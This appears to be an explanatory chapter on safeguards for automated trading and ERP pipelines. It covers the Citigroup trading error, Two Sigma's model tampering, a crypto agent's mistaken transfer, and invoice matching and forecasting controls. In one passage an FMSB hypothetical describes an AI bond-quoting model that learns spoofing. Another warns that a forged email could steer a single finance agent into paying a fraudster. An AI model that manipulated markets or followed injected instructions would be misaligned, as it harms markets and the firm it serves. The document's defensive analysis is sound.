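On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that at 8:54 the trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created a basket of sell orders worth $444 billion.

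The trader checked the total in a field that would normally have shown the mistake. But a data feed was down, and the software had replaced the missing price with −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of UK banks, reports that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The others were soft blocks, which the trader overrode with one click without reading them all. A last box showed a value of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

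| Stage | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Orders that hard blocks canceled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Orders that went on to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Orders that the trading system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| Orders that began trading before controls suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still free to trade until the trader canceled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
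| Shares actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trading algorithm spread the sales over the day, so it sold less than 1% of what it had received in about 14 minutes. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 and, after several attempts, canceled the orders at 9:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

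The people assigned to monitor trading didn't stop it. The team that normally watched this desk's orders was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the other eight at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had canceled.

A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk had a hard limit only on each stock, set at $2 billion, more than 34 times the value of the entire intended sale. London also had a soft warning for the whole basket, but because a price was missing, it showed only that the value "cannot be found", and the trader could override it like the other warnings. A control should block an order when it can't calculate the value it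 is meant to check.

Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, and the PRA faulted it for not testing how a trade passed through all of them. In a model-driven pipeline, the forecast, the sizing code and the gateway could likewise each pass their own tests even though two of them use different units.

### Two Sigma and its model settings

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, trades on the forecasts of computer models. By March 2019, employees had recognized that weak access controls let modelers change the models' parameters without approval, but the firm didn't fix the problem until August 2023. In the meantime, one modeler made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, and Two Sigma made investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made.

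In a settlement announced in January 2025, Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties (SEC, 2025). The firm had already repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. The settlement also covered violations of whistleblower protections, so the penalty doesn't reflect the model failures alone. In September 2025 the SEC sued the modeler for fraud, alleging that the scheme had brought in millions of dollars in incentive pay, and federal prosecutors announced criminal charges.

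Price collars and size limits probably would not have caught these changes, because an altered model can produce orders that look normal. The firm needed controls on who could alter the model. In a decision pipeline, the settings to protect include the threshold and any formula that corrects the probabilities. If someone lowers the fund's threshold from 53% to 51%, the fund will start making trades that lose money after costs, and its earlier tests will no longer apply.

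The fund can store those settings where modelers can read but not change them, and require a second person to approve each change. The gateway can reject proposals from any version that lacks this approval. The gateway's limits need the same protection, since a modeler who can raise the maximum order size can get around the gateway.

### An AI agent that gave away its tokens

An AI agent wrongly moved money on 22 February 2026, as a gift rather than a trade. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built an agent called Lobstar Wilde and given it $50,000 in cryptocurrency and an account on X. A stranger created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens at a time and sending them to people who asked it for money.

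Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explains the mistake in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session crashed because a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent relearned from them that it gave away tokens, but not that its wallet already held millions of them. When someone asked for about $320, supposedly for an uncle's medical treatment, the agent bought about $300 of tokens and then checked its balance. It found 52 million tokens, treated all of them as the new purchase and sent them.

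Reports differ on how much the transfer was worth. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) gives about $250,000, citing the bot's own account. Pash gives roughly $450,000, and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. These are paper values for a token with few buyers, and the recipient reportedly managed to sell only about $40,000 worth (Finance Magnates, *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*).

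Finance Magnates also gives a different explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent a thousand times as many. Pash's explanation is more convincing because he examined the agent's files, and because the decimal error would have emptied the wallet only if its balance happened to be a thousand times the intended gift.

The agent had just checked its balance, and the number was correct, so it had no reason to report low confidence. Finder writes that the agent's instructions included "make no mistakes", which didn't prevent the error. A rule outside the agent that capped each payment at $500 would have stopped the transfer under either explanation. The rule would need a token price obtained independently of the agent, or a cap on the number of tokens.

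Ordinary investors now face similar risks. Finder reviewed five platforms, including Robinhood and Coinbase, that introduced AI trading agents for retail customers in 2026, and found that all five leave the risk of bad investment decisions with the customer. Robinhood requires customers to fund a separate account for the agent, which limits losses if the agent can't borrow or draw on the customer's other money.

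### What US and EU rules require

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It covers brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that give customers this access. According to SEC staff, their controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset total credit or capital limits, exceed suitable price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the firm must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. The firm must also review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

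The rule lets the broker set the limits. A fund that trades through a broker therefore has some protection even if it has no controls of its own. But the broker bases its limits partly on what it can afford to lose, which may be far more than the fund can.

RTS 6, a set of technical standards under the EU financial markets law MiFID II, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have price collars, maximum order values and volumes, message limits and repeated-execution throttles. Firms need a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their open orders. They must also test their algorithms before use and after any material change, monitor trading in real time and assess their own compliance every year.

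The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explained how regulators should apply these standards in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (26 February 2026). Under the briefing, a limit doesn't count as a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can override it, and traders should not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting an order. ESMA also recommends that soft blocks take some effort to dismiss, for example by making the trader enter the order again. Citigroup's system, which let a trader override hundreds of warnings with a single click, would fall well short of that recommendation.

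### How ESMA and the FMSB treat AI

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA applies the existing rules to it. If a model determines whether, when or how much to trade, the firm is engaged in algorithmic trading, even if a person approves every order. A model that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided no algorithm handles the execution. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually.

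A firm that uses another company's model remains fully responsible for complying with the rules, so a fund that trades on Jev's probabilities can't pass this responsibility to TypeSafe. The firm must also be able to suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent.

ESMA says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change. A fund that refits its probability correction every week could end up with a very different system from the one it tested. If the fund uses a hosted model, the vendor may also update it without telling the fund.

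ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. That will be hard with a decision model whose output includes no reasons. The FMSB sees practical limits to explaining complex models, and would put more effort into monitoring their outputs and limiting the damage they can do. The FMSB's approach is more practical for blocking a bad order, because a price collar works whether or not anyone understands the forecast. An explanation becomes more useful after a failure, when the firm has to decide whether to switch the model back on.

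The FMSB reports that firms mostly use AI for parts of larger trading systems, such as forecasting prices or trading volume. It found no fully autonomous market-facing AI and no generative AI used directly for trading. These findings cover wholesale markets and come from firms that would have to follow any new rules. Outside those markets, the models in Nof1's Alpha Arena had already traded without human approval.

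One of the FMSB's hypothetical cases also shows where pre-trade limits are not enough. An AI model trained by trial and error to quote corporate bond prices might learn that placing large orders and quickly canceling them helps its other orders get filled. This is a form of market manipulation called spoofing. Each order could pass the size and price checks, so the FMSB also calls for controls that look for prohibited patterns across many orders.

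### What tight limits cost

Traders can reasonably object that limits also block good orders, and the lost profit may be the smallest part of the harm. If a fund buys one stock and tries to sell another as a hedge, but a limit blocks the sale, the fund is left with a risk it meant to avoid. A kill switch can do this to every unfinished hedge at once. When prices fall sharply, limits may stop many firms from buying at the same moment, which can push prices down further. Citigroup had a legitimate reason to loosen one of its price controls in March 2020, when the pandemic had made ordinary price moves much larger.

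The example fund loses little profit when its limits wrongly block an order. It expects to make about $12.50 on a $50,000 order, so 200 wrong blocks a year would cost it about $2,500. The mistaken $2.5 million order would lose $25,000 if the share fell by 1%, which is a normal daily move. That loss is about as much as ten years of wrong blocks would cost.

Even a loose limit can prevent the worst losses. The hard limit on Citigroup's New York desk was $4 billion, about 70 times the sale the London trader intended, but it would still have canceled the $444 billion basket. At Knight, a $100 million limit on the total position would have stopped the router within a minute, assuming the positions grew steadily.

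Firms can also reduce the disruption that a block causes. Citigroup's hard blocks removed 58 of the 349 stocks and let the rest continue. If the basket had been genuine, the remaining orders would no longer have matched the index, so canceling the whole basket would have been safer. After a loss limit trips, the gateway can still accept orders that reduce the fund's positions, as long as it has an accurate record of them. A complete stop is safer when staff can't quickly work out where the positions came from, as happened at Knight.

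When markets are unusually volatile, a risk manager outside the trading desk can raise a limit for a few hours, but it should then return automatically to its old level. Citigroup raised its price control from 5% to 15% and didn't review it for more than two years. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

The objection carries more weight for market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell and earn a little on each of many trades. They lose income whenever a limit interrupts them, and other traders lose someone to trade with. ESMA lets firms set their own limits according to the type of trading and how volatile each market is, which allows market makers looser limits. But no firm can prevent its competitors' limits from tripping at the same time as its own, so exchanges also pause trading when prices move too quickly.

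## Connecting model outputs to enterprise resource planning software

A wrong invoice can stay in an ERP system for months while other parts of the software rely on it, whereas a mistaken share purchase usually shows up quickly because it affects the fund's profit or loss the same day. When the manufacturer's pipeline posts the €4,180 invoice for brackets, the ERP software adds the amount to the firm's debts, schedules the payment and lowers the cash forecast. Each step uses the €4,180 but not the model's 0.97 probability.

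### How an uncertain match becomes a definite debt

ERP software is built to record entries that someone has already decided on. A posting needs a definite amount, date and account, and its debits must equal its credits. A person or rule with the necessary authority has to release it, and an auditor must be able to trace it to a document. To post a €4,180 invoice for brackets, the software debits that amount to an account for goods received but not yet invoiced and credits it to the supplier. It has no way to record a 97% chance that the company owes the money. Posting 97% of the amount, or €4,055, would almost certainly be wrong whether or not the invoice matched.

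Suppose the firm posts 1,000 invoices of this size, each with a calibrated 0.97 probability of matching its order and delivery. About 30 of them, worth some €125,000, won't match, but the accounts will show the full €4.18 million as owed and the payment run will pay all 1,000 invoices.

The Food Manufacturing opinion article *Your ERP Runs on Certainty. The AI You Bolted On Doesn't* argues that ERP software always produces the same output from the same input, while AI gives only the most likely answer, so the two can't safely share a critical task without controls between them. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because clerks also make uncertain judgments and accounts have always included estimates, such as the share of customers' debts that a firm doesn't expect to collect. But accountants label these estimates and revise them regularly, whereas an automatic posting looks the same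 as one a clerk checked unless the pipeline attaches the probability, the model version and a batch number to the entry.

### Reading invoices and matching them to orders

Microsoft sells Invoice capture, a tool for its ERP product Dynamics 365 Finance. The tool reads an invoice and gives each field, such as the amount or the supplier's name, a confidence score from 0 to 100, according to Microsoft's *Invoice capture solution configuration groups*. It then identifies the supplier account and the purchase order, and checks that no required field is missing. If the invoice passes, the tool transfers it to Dynamics 365 Finance, where the firm can compare it with the order and the delivery.

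Two settings determine whether a person sees the invoice before the transfer. "Use confidence score" turns the check for low scores on or off. Microsoft lists three values for "Manual review required": always, for errors or warnings, and for errors only. Administrators also choose which scores count as warnings and which as errors. If a firm treats a score of 60 as a warning and requires review only for errors, an invoice amount with that score would trigger a warning but go through without anyone looking at it.

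A high score means only that the software probably read the text correctly. A forged invoice with a clearly printed amount and bank account can score 99 on every field. Microsoft says that the text is usually accurate even when the score is low, and that scores are often low because the model was trained on too few similar invoices. Scores don't improve with use, because Microsoft doesn't train this model on customers' data without permission. A firm with unusual suppliers may therefore get many false warnings and be tempted to turn off the check for every supplier. Changing the settings for individual suppliers, which Microsoft allows, is safer.

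One option for invoices with purchase orders is for the software to read only the top part of the invoice, including the order number, and copy the individual lines from the order. This can also weaken the comparison between the invoice and the order. If the firm ordered 200 brackets and the supplier billed for 220, the lines will still show 200, and the firm has to catch the difference from the invoice total.

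After the transfer, the invoice is still pending or in a journal, so staff can correct or remove it before posting. A firm can also set its approval workflow to post matching invoices automatically, which removes the last human check. After posting, accountants cancel an invoice with a credit note or a reversing entry. If the firm has already paid, it must also recover the money or deduct it from the supplier's next bill.

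Oracle's Payables Agent, so far released only to selected customers, uses flags instead of a confidence score. *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control* describes anomaly checks that run as soon as an invoice enters the system. A flagged invoice stops until a user cancels it, corrects it or overrides the flag. Other invoices continue through validation towards payment. Oracle claims that this prevents duplicate and fraudulent payments, but it can do so only for invoices the checks flag.

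A firm can also give the Payables Agent its written procedures, and the software turns them into fixed rules. This is a sensible use of a language model, because an accountant can check one rule before it applies to thousands of invoices. If nobody checks the rule, a mistake in it can affect every invoice it covers.

### Matching payments to open invoices

Suppose a customer owes the manufacturer for three invoices of €4,180 each and pays €8,360, with only "brackets October" as the reference. The payment covers two invoices, but the bank statement doesn't show which two. An accountant might know that this customer always pays the oldest invoices first. SAP Cash Application, an add-on to SAP's ERP software, learns such habits from how accountants matched earlier payments to invoices.

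SAP describes the process in a training course. The ERP software first applies fixed rules to the bank statement. These rules clear most payments by linking each one to its invoices and marking both as settled. A scheduled job then sends the open invoices to SAP's matching service, and a second job requests proposed matches for the payments that the rules didn't clear. The model therefore gets the difficult payments, so a firm should measure its accuracy on those.

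The "Target Accuracy for Proposals" setting determines how confident the model must be before the software shows its proposal to an accountant. The software clears a payment without an accountant only if the model's confidence meets a separate threshold, "Target Auto-Clear Accuracy", and the "Automatic Posting / Clearing" checkbox is on. The word "accuracy" is misleading because the firm is setting a minimum confidence, which indicates accuracy only if the model is calibrated. A model can be wrong even at 100% confidence, so the firm still has to test those matches, although SAP's course describes a setting of 100% as allowing automatic posting only when the system is "absolutely sure".

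SAP's version for contract accounting, which serves businesses with very many customers, has three thresholds. *Step 1*, SAP's lesson on setting it up, gives 90%, 70% and 50% as example values. An optional check tests whether the proposed match can clear an open invoice.

| Model's confidence | Without the optional check | With the optional check |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | An accountant matches the payment | Same |
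| 50–70% | An accountant matches the payment | The software tests whether the match can clear an invoice |
| 70–90% | The software shows the proposal to an accountant | Same |
| 90% or more | The software clears the payment if "Clear Automatically" is on | The software tests the match first. If it fails, the confidence drops to 70% and an accountant sees the proposal |

A firm should replace these example values with thresholds based on its own costs. Even when a match scores above the threshold, SAP clears the payment only if the proposed invoices are still open and the match satisfies all the other clearing rules. Checking that the invoices are open prevents the software from settling the same invoice twice. But if two customers each owe €4,180 and a payment for that amount arrives, both invoices are open and both match the amount, so the rules don't identify which customer has paid.

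An accountant can undo a wrong match by resetting the clearing, which reopens the payment and the invoice. This corrects the accounts, but by then the firm may have sent a reminder to a customer who had already paid, or delivered more goods on credit to one who hadn't.

SAP advertises a 71% reduction in the effort of matching customers' payments. Even if accurate, that figure doesn't measure how many of the automatic matches were wrong, since a firm could eliminate the effort by accepting every proposed match without checking it.

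### From a demand forecast to a purchase order

ERP software can also turn a forecast into an order to a supplier. In SAP's planning software, a planning run adds safety stock, the extra units held in case demand is higher than expected, to the forecast demand. It then subtracts the stock in the warehouse and the deliveries already on their way. If a firm expects to sell 1,000 units and wants 128 as safety stock, but has 300 in the warehouse and 200 on the way, it needs another 628. The software creates a purchase requisition, an internal request to buy that quantity.

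The forecast's uncertainty enters this calculation only through the safety stock. SAP's formula for forecast-based planning is

safety stock = R × √W × MAD

where MAD is the mean absolute deviation, the average size of past forecast errors, and W is the delivery time divided by the length of a forecast period. R depends on the "Service level" field in the item's record, which sets how likely the stock should be to cover demand. For a service level of 90%, R is about 1.6. If the average error is 80 units and delivery takes one period, the safety stock is 128 units. A firm that loads forecasts from an outside model has to update the error figure too, or the safety stock will still reflect the old model's errors.

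A buyer normally checks the requisition and turns it into a purchase order. If the "Automatic PO" indicator is on for both the item and the supplier, a scheduled job can create the order without the buyer. Staff can delete a wrong requisition at no cost. Once the order has gone to the supplier, the firm needs the supplier's agreement to cancel it. After delivery, the firm has to return the goods, sell them at a discount or store them.

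### A forecast with half the true spread

Suppose each unit the firm is short costs it $9 in lost profit, and each unit left over at the end of the week costs it $1. Ordering one more unit is worthwhile as long as $9 times the chance of needing it exceeds $1 times the chance of not needing it. These amounts are equal when the chance of not needing it is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, so the firm should order enough to cover demand in 90% of weeks.

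The model forecasts weekly demand as a normal distribution with an average of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 100. To cover demand in 90% of weeks, the firm orders 1,128 units, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If the true standard deviation is 200, the order is only 0.64 standard deviations above the average, and demand exceeds it in about 26% of weeks.

| | Units ordered | Weeks with a shortage | Average units short | Average units left over | Average weekly cost |
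|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm expects | 1,128 | 10% | 4.7 | 133 | $175 |
| What happens | 1,128 | 26% | 31.6 | 160 | $444 |
| With the correct spread | 1,256 | 10% | 9.5 | 266 | $351 |

The average number of units short is almost seven times what the firm expected, because shortages are both larger and more frequent. A correct forecast would have saved the firm $93 a week on this one item, though the cost would still have been above $175 because more variable demand is more expensive to serve. A large warehouse may hold thousands of items.

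The average forecast of 1,000 was correct throughout, so checking only the average would not have revealed the problem. The firm could notice it by counting the weeks with shortages. Over half a year, it would expect two or three and would get about seven.

Errors in the average forecast can be more expensive. The Food Manufacturing article describes a hypothetical AI model that wrongly forecasts a rise in orders. If nobody checks the forecast, the ERP software buys materials the firm doesn't need. If the model wrongly forecasts a drop, the software could cancel deliveries and leave the firm short of materials. Zillow Offers made a similar mistake with much more expensive inventory when it relied on its price forecasts and paid too much for houses.

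In 2001, Nike blamed new planning software from i2 for about $100 million in lost sales in one quarter, after it had ordered too many of some shoes and too few of others. The software company blamed how Nike had set up the system. A planner who reviews the orders may catch such errors, though planners' changes can also make a good forecast worse.

### When the pipeline's own errors become its data

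Shortages can distort the next forecast. When a firm sells out, its sales records leave out the demand it couldn't meet. In the stock example, average demand is 1,000 units a week, but if the firm orders 1,128 units, it sells 968 on average. Recorded sales also vary less than demand, with a standard deviation of about 157 instead of 200, because they can't exceed the stock.

Suppose the model now learns from those sales and the firm again orders to the 90th percentile. The next order is 1,169 units, which is better than 1,128, because the model's estimate of how much sales vary has increased. If the firm repeats this many times, the order settles at about 1,209 units. The correct order is 1,256, so the firm would keep running out in about 15% of weeks while its software showed 10%.

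A firm that keeps no safety stock does much worse. If it first orders 1,000 units and then always orders its average recorded sales, its orders fall to 920, then 874, then 842, and keep falling. Each shortage lowers recorded sales, which lowers the next order and causes more shortages. The software would show demand falling steadily even though customers wanted as much as before.

The firm can break this loop by marking the weeks in which it sold out and setting the model to treat sales in those weeks as the minimum demand. A manufacturer often has better data than a shop because its customers order in advance, so it can forecast from the quantities they ordered instead of the quantities it shipped.

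Payment matching can have a similar feedback loop. SAP's contract accounting version builds its training data from records of successfully cleared payments. If those records include wrong automatic matches that nobody reversed, the model learns its own mistakes as correct answers. Higher automation makes this more likely, because accountants make fewer of the matches themselves. The firm can counter this by sending a small random sample of high-confidence matches to accountants and using their answers in training.

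### Safeguards around a posting

Approval limits by value are the simplest protection. The ERP software sends any document above, say, €10,000 to a manager, regardless of the model's confidence. As with share orders, the firm also needs to limit the total, in this case for each supplier over a day or a week, to catch large sums split into small invoices.

Separation of duties means that no one person controls a whole transaction. The employee who adds a supplier can't also approve its invoices or release payments to it, so a fraud usually needs two people. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving one AI agent access to email, procurement, the ERP system and payments can put all these controls under a single identity. A forged email could then make the same agent change the supplier's bank account, accept an invoice and pay it.

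The Payables Agent for Business Central, Microsoft's ERP product for smaller firms, has its own user account. By default, the agent has only the permissions it needs to process suppliers' invoices, according to *Set up Payables Agent (preview)*. Administrators can add permissions, so auditors should check which ones it currently has. If the agent creates a new supplier, the supplier stays blocked until someone releases it, according to *Payables Agent overview (preview)*.

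If one agent prepares a payment and another approves it from a separate account, they may still make the same mistake if both use the same model and read the same forged email. The approval should come from a person, or at least from a check that uses other evidence, such as a phone call to the number the firm already had on file.

Staging keeps a proposed entry out of the accounts until a person or program releases it. *Nine Elements of Future ERP AI Automation*, from the SAP handbook publisher SAP PRESS, recommends four steps: the AI proposes an action, the software simulates its effect on the accounts, the responsible person approves it, and the software then carries it out. The simulation is useful because a posting can look reasonable on screen and still go to the wrong account.

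A firm that finds this too slow can post invoices at once and hold back only the payments. Most suppliers allow several weeks to pay, so a two-day hold does little harm and gives staff time to reverse an entry before the firm pays. A change to a supplier's bank account should trigger a longer hold, because the payment may be impossible to recover.

Duplicate invoices can come from the supplier, who emails an invoice and then attaches it again to a reminder. They can also come from the pipeline, which may resend an invoice after a lost confirmation, just as a trading engine may resend an order. The pipeline should give each invoice a permanent reference and reuse it on every attempt, so that the ERP software can reject the second copy. To catch suppliers' duplicates, the software has to compare the supplier, invoice number, date and amount. Matching the invoice number alone isn't enough, because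 a reading error can turn "1045" into "1O45", with a letter in place of the zero.

The last safeguard is reversing the wrong entries. Accountants do this by adding an opposite entry rather than deleting the original, so that both stay visible. This works well for a single mistake, but if a faulty update misposts 3,600 invoices and each reversal takes a clerk five minutes, the cleanup takes 300 hours. If every entry has a batch number, staff can find all the faulty ones and reverse them together. Reversals can't change decisions that managers have already made using the wrong figures, such as a loan application based on last month's accounts.

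### How far AI agents write to ERP systems

Few large companies let AI agents act in their systems without approval. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 60 senior technology executives at US firms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. All of the wholesalers, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms limited agents to looking up information. Only 5% of the retailers let agents act, and only with a person's approval. If the three groups were the same size, that 5% was one company. No firm fully allowed autonomous action.

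*Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026), a later survey that PYMNTS published in October, found a similar gap between using AI and letting it act. In the survey, 80% of finance teams used generative AI to manage cash flow, up from 16% a year earlier, but only 5% used AI agents for it, compared with 6% in 2025.

Other surveys report higher numbers because they cover AI in general. O'Bannon (2026), in *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI*, cites a report in which 67% of finance teams already ran AI in accounts payable, the department that handles suppliers' invoices, but only 39% were organized to run it at scale. Gartner (2025) found that 37% of the finance departments that had adopted AI used accounts payable automation. These figures don't show how many of the systems post entries on their own.

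The surveys of agents probably understate how much AI writes to ERP systems without approval. A firm that has turned on SAP's automatic clearing lets a model clear invoices when its confidence is high enough, but the firm's executives may not count that as an agent. The same applies to a firm that reviews scanned invoices only when there are errors. These settings have attracted less attention than agents, although they can remove human approval just as completely.

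Microsoft is more cautious with its agent than with its older invoice tool. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* states that the agent creates drafts, never posts an invoice without explicit human approval, and always needs approval to turn a draft into a purchase invoice. The preview overview is less strict, and makes review of the draft depend on the settings and the agent's confidence. But a purchase invoice in Business Central doesn't affect the accounts until someone posts it, so under both documents the most important step still needs a person. Braintree, which sells Microsoft's software, adds that the approval step works only if people read what they approve.

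In May 2026, SAP announced its Autonomous Suite, which it says will run agents across finance, purchasing, supply chains, personnel and customer service. ERP Today's *SAP’s Autonomous Finance Push Turns CFO Attention to Governance* (2026) advises finance chiefs to check whether every agent action leaves evidence that auditors can use without reconstructing the decision.

SAP has also restricted other companies' agents. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that SAP's new policy bars them from calling its interfaces to plan, select or carry out actions, except through routes that SAP endorses. According to ASUG, an SAP user group, these routes include SAP's own Joule agents and a gateway in its integration software. SAP attributes the policy to a surge in automated traffic and to "shadow agents" that can bypass security controls. Forrester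 thinks customers should push back. In *New SAP API Policy* (2026), the German-speaking user group DSAG asked SAP to clarify the rules.

The policy matters less for a pipeline in which ordinary code determines what to post and uses a decision model only to get a probability, because the model never chooses an action in SAP. But the boundary isn't clear, so a firm should get SAP's written answer on whether the policy covers such a pipeline before building it.

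Public reports of failures tend to come from users who need help. On Oracle's community forum, a customer reported that incoming invoices failed with the message "No Data to Interface" after the firm updated its software and turned on the Payables Agent. The post doesn't establish that the agent caused the problem. Such a failure delays payments, and unpaid suppliers will tell the firm, but suppliers have less reason to report being paid twice.

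## Deciding which decisions a person should check

People are the slowest and most expensive part of most decision pipelines. PayPal's in-house decision model, which Weng and colleagues describe, judges 1,000 records of coding sessions in about three minutes for about six cents. A clerk who spends three minutes on each case, at $6 a review, would take 50 hours and cost $6,000. An invoice can usually wait until tomorrow for review, but a forecast of a share's return over the next day loses value while it waits. Some evidence also suggests that reviewers can make the results worse, which would be a reason to remove them even if their time were free.

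### When overrides lose money

A person overrides a system when they replace its output with their own decision. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how overrides affected profits at a car-parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended products to remove from stores, and the merchants, the staff who choose what the stores sell, could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

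The merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for the software to learn from, while a merchant may know why demand is about to rise. With an old product, the software has years of sales data, and the merchant may be reluctant to drop it.

A later experiment had the opposite result on average. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a spare-parts chain where merchants could change the demand forecast but the software still calculated how much to stock. These changes increased profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. The results may differ because a merchant who corrects a forecast adds information and leaves the calculation to the software, while one who overrides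 the final decision replaces the calculation too. But the two experiments also involved different decisions and products.

When Kesavan and colleagues ranked the 17,476 products by the previous year's gross margin, the top tenth accounted for 66% of the net gain and the top fifth for 97%. In some of the lower groups, the merchants' changes reduced profits. If the merchants had adjusted only the top three-tenths, the total gain would have been about 7% larger, with less than a third of the work. That figure comes from picking the best groups after the results were known, so a retailer that adopted the rule should expect a smaller improvement.

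Kesavan and colleagues also work out when a change improves a forecast. If ε is the forecast's error and η is the amount the merchant adds, the variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η)

The merchant's change always adds its own variance, var(η). It reduces the total variance only if the covariance between the change and the forecast's error is below −½ × var(η), so the merchant must tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. In the experiment, the changes added 2,361 to the variance and the covariance was −2,065, so the variance fell by about 1,770. A merchant with useful information can still make the forecast worse by changing it too much or too erratically.

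In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. On average, staff adjusted 75% of the software's forecasts. At the three companies that weren't retailers, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large adjustments usually helped, perhaps because people make them only when they have a good reason. Small ones made little difference or reduced accuracy.

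Downward adjustments worked much better than upward ones, more than a third of which went in the wrong direction. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) also attributes this to optimism. If the three companies had banned upward adjustments, the improvement would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6. A complete ban would be impractical because sales promotions raise demand, but companies could require planners to give a reason before raising a forecast.

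At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments increased the average error from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent shortages, which should be higher than expected demand. Counting every gap between their figures and sales as a mistake would therefore underrate them. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only slightly more than half of the products.

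### Amazon's automated purchasing

Amazon removed most of the people from these decisions, starting with media products, according to Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*. In randomized trials lasting several months, staff managed some products in the usual way and algorithms managed others. Staff could override the algorithms but seldom did. Around 2014, Amazon fully automated whole categories. By its own account, more products stayed in stock and costs fell, but it gives no figures for either.

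The program, later called Hands off the Wheel, spread to forecasting, ordering and pricing. Amazon set targets for the share of actions to be taken without people, according to a book excerpt in TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*. Managers discouraged manual changes, and some changes needed a senior manager's approval. Employees also had to justify every override, which made them reluctant to intervene, according to a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018).

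The low override rate in the first trials was some evidence that the algorithms worked, because staff were free to intervene. A low rate under Hands off the Wheel was much weaker evidence, because an employee who saw a mistake had a reason to leave it alone. A firm that wants to learn from overrides should therefore make them easy during the trial and check whether each one improved the result.

Some of the remaining staff moved from placing orders to finding faults in the data. TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, a second excerpt from the book, reports that Amazon's forecasting system once produced no forecasts for some basic fashion products, such as white socks. The director of machine learning ordered a review, which found 58,000 color categories, many of them misspellings or variants. Forecasting returned to normal after Amazon standardized the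 colors.

### What people can add

Anyone who has bought socks would recognize a missing forecast for white ones as a mistake. But the software had produced no forecast, so there was no low probability to trigger a referral to a person. People can catch some failures that nobody anticipated if they review the output and have the authority to act.

People also have information that never reaches the model. A brand might tell an Amazon buyer about a coming advertising campaign, and the buyer could increase the order before any change appeared in sales. An accounts clerk can call a supplier to ask whether it really changed its bank account. Firms can reduce this advantage by feeding more emails and notes into the model, but someone still has to find and record the information.

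Reviewers also produce the labels that a firm needs to test its model. If the manufacturer stops checking invoices with a probability above 0.985, it will no longer know how many of them are wrong. It could go on for months using a threshold based on old invoices. Even if reviewing those invoices costs more than the errors it prevents, the firm needs to check a sample of them.

### Automation bias

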